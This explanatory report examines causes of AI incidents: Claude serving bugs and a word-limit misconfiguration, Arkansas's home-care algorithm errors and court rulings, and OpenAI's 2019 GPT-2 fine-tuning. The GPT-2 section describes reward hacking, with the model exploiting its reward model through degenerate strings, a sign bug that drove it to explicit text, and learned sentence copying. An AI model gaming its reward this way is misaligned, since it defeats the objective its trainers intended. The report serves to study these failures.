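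The instruction to be brief is the hardest of the three to classify, because a system prompt is text that a developer writes to control a program, much like code. Anthropic intended the 25-word limit, so it wasn't a bug. If the team had agreed on 250 words and someone had typed 25, that would have been a bug, or at least a misconfiguration. It wasn't really a learned failure either, since a model that writes less when told to is behaving properly. Some AI incidents result from a bad decision that the software and the model both carry out correctly.

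Users couldn't have told these causes apart, because less reasoning, lost reasoning and a word limit can all make a model seem careless. They could learn which one was a bug only from Anthropic's account of what it had intended.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

Engineers find faults much faster when requests fail outright. On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 were returning errors. Anthropic announced at 10:34 UTC that it had identified the cause and at 10:40 that it had deployed a fix, according to its *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The routing error of 2025, by contrast, lasted a month. Slightly worse answers, like the misdirected data in the ChatGPT leak, produce no error messages for engineers to count.

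Anthropic's quality tests missed the decline in 2025. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another likely reason is that a fault affecting a small share of requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a healthy model gets 80% right. Chance moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points from one run to the next. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted and scored 20 points lower, the average would fall by only 0.16 points, too little to notice. At 16%, it would fall by 3.2 points, but only if the test questions passed through the same routing code as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users.

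The faults also obscured each other. In 2025 they produced different symptoms on different platforms, so some users saw Thai characters, others saw vaguely poor answers and many saw nothing wrong. In *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, Anthropic reported two bugs on 9 September and called both resolved, but three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3. Complaints had jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic had no good way of matching complaints to recent changes, so nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change.

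Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users' privacy, but it also meant that engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault.

The complaints were also open to some doubt. Code picks tokens at random, so anyone can get a run of bad answers from a model that is working properly. During an earlier wave of complaints in 2024, Anthropic's Alex Albert said in a statement, which Willison also reprinted, that a first investigation had found no widespread issue and that neither the model nor its serving software had changed. In 2026, one user quoted in Fortune found Claude Code "barely usable" in the days after Anthropic had reversed all three changes, which may have been due to another fault or to chance.

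The March 2026 bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's daily use of Claude Code. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Many employees used a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One experiment, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

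Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. Opus 4.7 came out six days after the fix, so customers could not have used it to catch the bug in time. The result is encouraging, but it is one test on a known bug, and Anthropic didn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

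### Suspicions of deliberate degradation

Many users believed that Anthropic was weakening Claude on purpose to save computing power. The company was in fact short of capacity. Its head of reliability, Todd Underwood, acknowledged capacity problems in July and August 2025, InfoQ reported. Nolan's Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) describes outages and new usage caps at peak hours in spring 2026, and quotes Anthropic as saying that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. Some customers also felt "gaslit", because the company had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

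Anthropic has denied the accusation each time, writing in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, accepted Anthropic's 2026 explanation and concluded that the complaints had a real basis but the models were not the cause.

The evidence for the compiler bug is good, since Anthropic published code that reproduces it. For the routing error and the misconfiguration, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account, because nobody else can inspect its servers. The postmortems make a strong case that these faults existed and explain many of the complaints, but they can't rule out that Anthropic was also saving computing power. An outsider could look for this by sending the same prompts at busy and quiet hours for several weeks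 and comparing the answers. Neither postmortem contains such a comparison.

The denial is also narrower than it may seem. Anthropic deliberately and openly lowered the default effort, knowing from its own tests that results would be slightly worse. It says it did this to shorten waiting times, but shorter reasoning also uses less computing power, so the change would have looked the same if the aim had been to save money.

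The same goes for clearing old reasoning. One commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* called latency "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave a different reason: somebody who returned to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour could use up a large part of their allowance with one message. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true.

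Users' investigations have similar limits. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away, with less reasoning. The analysis is much better evidence than an impression that Claude seems dumber, and it fits the causes that Anthropic later identified, but it can't show whether anyone wanted the decline. Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied before the postmortem that one of the settings involved hid the reasoning without changing it.

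InfoQ also reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. But the phrases this user quotes, such as "short and concise", are not the ones Anthropic had withdrawn. They may be evidence that Claude Code's system prompt still contained other instructions to be brief, but not that Anthropic had kept the 25-word limit.

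## Errors in a computed score: Arkansas care hours and GPT-2 training

Some programs calculate a score that later steps depend on. If the score is wrong, those steps can all work properly and still produce a bad result. Such a score set the hours of home care that disabled people received in Arkansas, and another determined what a language model learned in a 2019 OpenAI experiment.

### From 286 questions to weekly hours

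Arkansas pays carers to visit elderly and disabled people who might otherwise have to live in a nursing home. The money comes from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of care they needed.

In January 2016 the state merged two older schemes into one, called ARChoices, and gave the decision to an algorithm named Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the federal government approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would begin to use an objective tool. The new procedure had four steps:

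1. A nurse goes through a questionnaire on a laptop. It has 286 questions, according to The Guardian's *What happened when a ‘wildly irrational’ algorithm made crucial healthcare decisions* (2021). For activities such as eating or turning over in bed, the nurse enters a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent).
2. The algorithm uses about 60 of the answers, including diagnoses, treatments and recent symptoms such as fever.
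3. A series of if-then rules, much like a flowchart, places the person in one of 23 groups.
4. The person receives the weekly hours that the state has set for that group. The nurse can't change the number.

Brant Fries of the University of Michigan was the main designer of the algorithm, which came from interRAI, an international group of health researchers. It estimates how much care each group of people needs relative to the others, for example twice as much, but Arkansas chose the actual hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas, which sued the state, says in its fact sheet *ARChoices* that the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set those hours.

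People wrote all of these rules, so none of the program's mistakes could have been learned from examples. Whether a flowchart is AI is debatable, but programs that apply experts' rules are one of the oldest kinds of AI. Unlike Ford's towing module, this program also took over a judgement that trained people used to make.

Many people lost care at their next assessment. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32 although his condition had not changed. The same happened to Tammy Dobbs, who also has cerebral palsy. A state review in May 2016 found that 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, told The Guardian that some people lay in their own waste and others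 got bed sores because nobody came to turn them.

### The errors that came out in court

Ledgerwood and an elderly woman named Ethel Jacobs sued the state in May 2016. At the trial that October, De Liban asked Fries to use Jacobs's assessment to work out her group. Fries's result differed from that of the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored Jacobs's hours.

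The state had hired a company, the Center for Information Management, to turn the algorithm into software, and its work had two separate problems. One was a conventional bug. The company had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. The company's president, Douglas Zimmer, accepted that this was the company's error.

The company also used a version of the algorithm that left out problems related to diabetes. Fries later estimated that this omission had disadvantaged about 19% of all beneficiaries. The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020) treats both problems as oversights by the company, but the diabetes problem is harder to classify. Zimmer had believed this version was the right one, and New York used it too. Fries denied that it was an error, although he told the state that the other version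 suited Arkansas slightly better. If the code did what its designers intended, the mistake was choosing that version, which is closer to a misconfiguration than to a bug.

An invented example shows how a coding error differs from a harsh rule. Suppose the algorithm adds up a person's scores for four activities. It gives 40 hours of care to people with cerebral palsy who score at least 16 in total, 30 hours to other people who score at least 16, and 20 hours to everyone else. The last column shows what happens if the code fails to register the diagnosis.

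| Person | Cerebral palsy | Total score | Hours under the rules | Hours with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 16 | 40 | 30 |
| B | No | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| C | Yes | 15 | 20 | 20 |

A loses 10 hours because of the bug. C gets half of A's correct allowance because of a single point, but the rules require this, so a programmer who checked the code against them would find no error.

The real algorithm had similar thresholds. For some people, scoring three instead of four on one item meant dozens fewer hours of care per month. Fries replied that there will always be people at the margin. He also told The Guardian that the system divides whatever money the state provides as fairly as possible and was never meant to calculate how much care people need. "We're not saying that the size of the pie is correct," he said.

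A rough calculation suggests that the design caused a substantial part of the losses. If the 4,000 people who lost hours were 47% of beneficiaries, there were about 8,500 beneficiaries, and Fries's 19% is about 1,600 people. The cerebral palsy error may have affected as many as 1,000 more, for a total of 2,600. Even if all 2,600 lost hours, about 1,400 people lost hours for other reasons. The two faults could still explain up to about two thirds of the cuts.

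Some wrong results had nothing to do with the code. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, and the algorithm used the answer as entered. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move a person into a group with fewer care hours, but Fries denied this.

The state had little ability to notice these errors. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Of 196 people who appealed at one stage, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds. To prove a miscalculation, they would have needed to know the correct result, and in Jacobs's case the algorithm's designer had to work that out.

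Other states still use interRAI's tools. KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026) summarises an NBC News report that almost 900 people with developmental disabilities in Nebraska lost funding after the state adopted one of these tools. The summary mentions no coding error, and cuts like these can happen without one.

### What the courts ordered

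Jacobs won part of her federal case in November 2016. The court ruled that the state had not properly explained the cut to her and issued a permanent injunction, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). It rejected her claim that the state lacked "ascertainable standards", meaning written rules clear enough for people to check a decision against. Brown and colleagues write that letters about cuts now had to refer to the person's assessment, their group and the algorithm, but did not have to explain in full how the algorithm worked. The state rewrote its letters and kept using the algorithm.

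In January 2017, seven beneficiaries sued in state court, arguing that the state had adopted the algorithm without telling the public enough about it. They also alleged that it had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). A temporary order in February protected the seven, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld it that November.

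On 14 May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule. Arkansas Online's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported that the state won approval for an emergency rule the same week. A court soon blocked that rule too. Arkansas moved to a new system in 2019. De Liban told The Markup that a new eligibility algorithm then removed about 30% of the people who had previously qualified.

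The judge objected to how the state had announced the change, and the federal court objected to how it had explained the cuts, so the ban was not a ruling on the software itself. Correcting the cerebral palsy code would not have satisfied either court, and the bug could have remained even if the state had announced the rule properly.

### Incidents 110 and 603

The AI Incident Database covers the Arkansas cuts twice, and Incident 110 is only about Arkansas. Its English description mentions both errors in the algorithm and outputs that "varied wildly despite small input changes", so it combines the bugs with the thresholds. A November 2025 copy of the English page lists only the CSETv1 taxonomy. In December 2026, the Japanese version, *インシデント 110*, listed CSETv1, GMF and MIT but gave no GMF values, so it doesn't show whether an annotator chose "Software Bug". The MIT labels are machine-generated,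 and the main one is "Loss of human agency and autonomy".

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 603* lists CSETv1 and MIT but not GMF. It is based on the Guardian article, covers several states, including Arkansas, and names Dobbs among the people harmed. Anyone who counts both incidents will count the Arkansas cuts twice.

Incident 603 also combines different causes. Idaho, another state in the incident, used its own budget formula. Brown and colleagues report that the state built the formula from only 733 of 3,512 records, and that a federal court found the formula's results so unreliable that they were unconstitutional. That problem is closer to a learned failure, because a formula based on poor data predicts poorly even when the spreadsheet calculates it correctly.

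The entries for incidents 110 and 603 do not name the company that made the cerebral palsy error. The first lists interRAI as the developer, and the second lists Fries and the state governments.

### The reward in the GPT-2 experiment

In 2019, OpenAI researchers used human judgements to train GPT-2, an early language model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes several tasks, including continuing a book excerpt in a positive and happy way. People read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the happiest. A second model, called the reward model, learned from these choices to score any continuation. GPT-2 then wrote about two million continuations, and the training code adjusted GPT-2's weights to make high-scoring text more likely.

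Training on the score alone doesn't work, because GPT-2 finds strange strings of words that the reward model happens to score highly. One sample from such a run includes the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the excerpt, y is the continuation, r is the reward model's score, and R is the total reward used in training. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write y after x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original model. If the model in training is much more likely to write a text than the original was, the logarithm is large and the total reward falls. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

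For the happy-text task, the researchers adjusted β to keep the average of this logarithm at about 10. That corresponds to a text becoming about 22,000 times as likely as before, or a factor of only about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

### Two flipped signs

While reorganising the code, someone on the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They describe the error only in words, but their remark makes sense if the first reversal applied to the total reward R, which already includes the penalty. The second reversal would then have restored the penalty, while the score r stayed reversed.

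The table shows the effect on three kinds of text. The scores are invented, β is 0.1, and L stands for the logarithm in the formula.

| Continuation | r | L | Intended: r − βL | Total reward reversed: −r + βL | Reported bug: −r − βL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and happy | 2 | 10 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Fluent and offensive | −3 | 10 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 60 | −7 | 7 | −5 |

With the intended formula, the happy text scores highest. If the total reward is reversed, gibberish scores highest, because the model is now rewarded for writing text the original model would almost never write. The reported bug heavily penalises gibberish again, and the fluent, offensive text scores highest. A simpler mistake that reversed r and left the penalty alone would have had the same result.

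The instructions had told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reward model had learned to give such text very low scores, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent excerpt. A more accurate reward model would have been better at guiding GPT-2 towards text that people disliked.

The researchers were asleep during the training run and found the problem only after it ended. They suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly line worker stop the line, could have prevented this by letting the raters stop the training. This implies that people were rating new text during the run and had no way to intervene. A small automatic test before training could also have caught the bug by checking that a plainly happy text receives a higher total reward than an equally fluent, offensive one.

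### A bug that produced a learned failure

The sign error changed GPT-2's behaviour by changing its weights, whereas the serving faults in Claude left the weights unchanged. Correcting the signs would prevent the same behaviour in the next training run, but it would not repair the model already trained. The researchers would have to discard that model or retrain it.

The training code did not run as intended, so strictly this was not a learned failure. But the code that ran the finished model worked correctly, and anyone investigating only that model would find bad behaviour it had learned. The bug explains why the model learned this behaviour, though fixing the code doesn't repair a model that has already been trained. GMF allows several causes per incident, so an annotator could record both the bug and the learned failure. Ziegler and colleagues report no harm to the public, so the episode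 is better evidence of how a bug can affect training than an example of an AI incident.

In OpenAI's summarisation experiments, GPT-2 learned an unwanted behaviour without any such bug. The researchers wanted it to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, but it mostly copied whole sentences, 98% of the time for the news articles. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that the raters preferred copied sentences, although OpenAI had only asked them to ensure accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. The training code had no sign error and worked as intended, so the remedy was to collect better judgements. The researchers planned to gather future ratings in separate batches, which would give them more time to check the raters' work.
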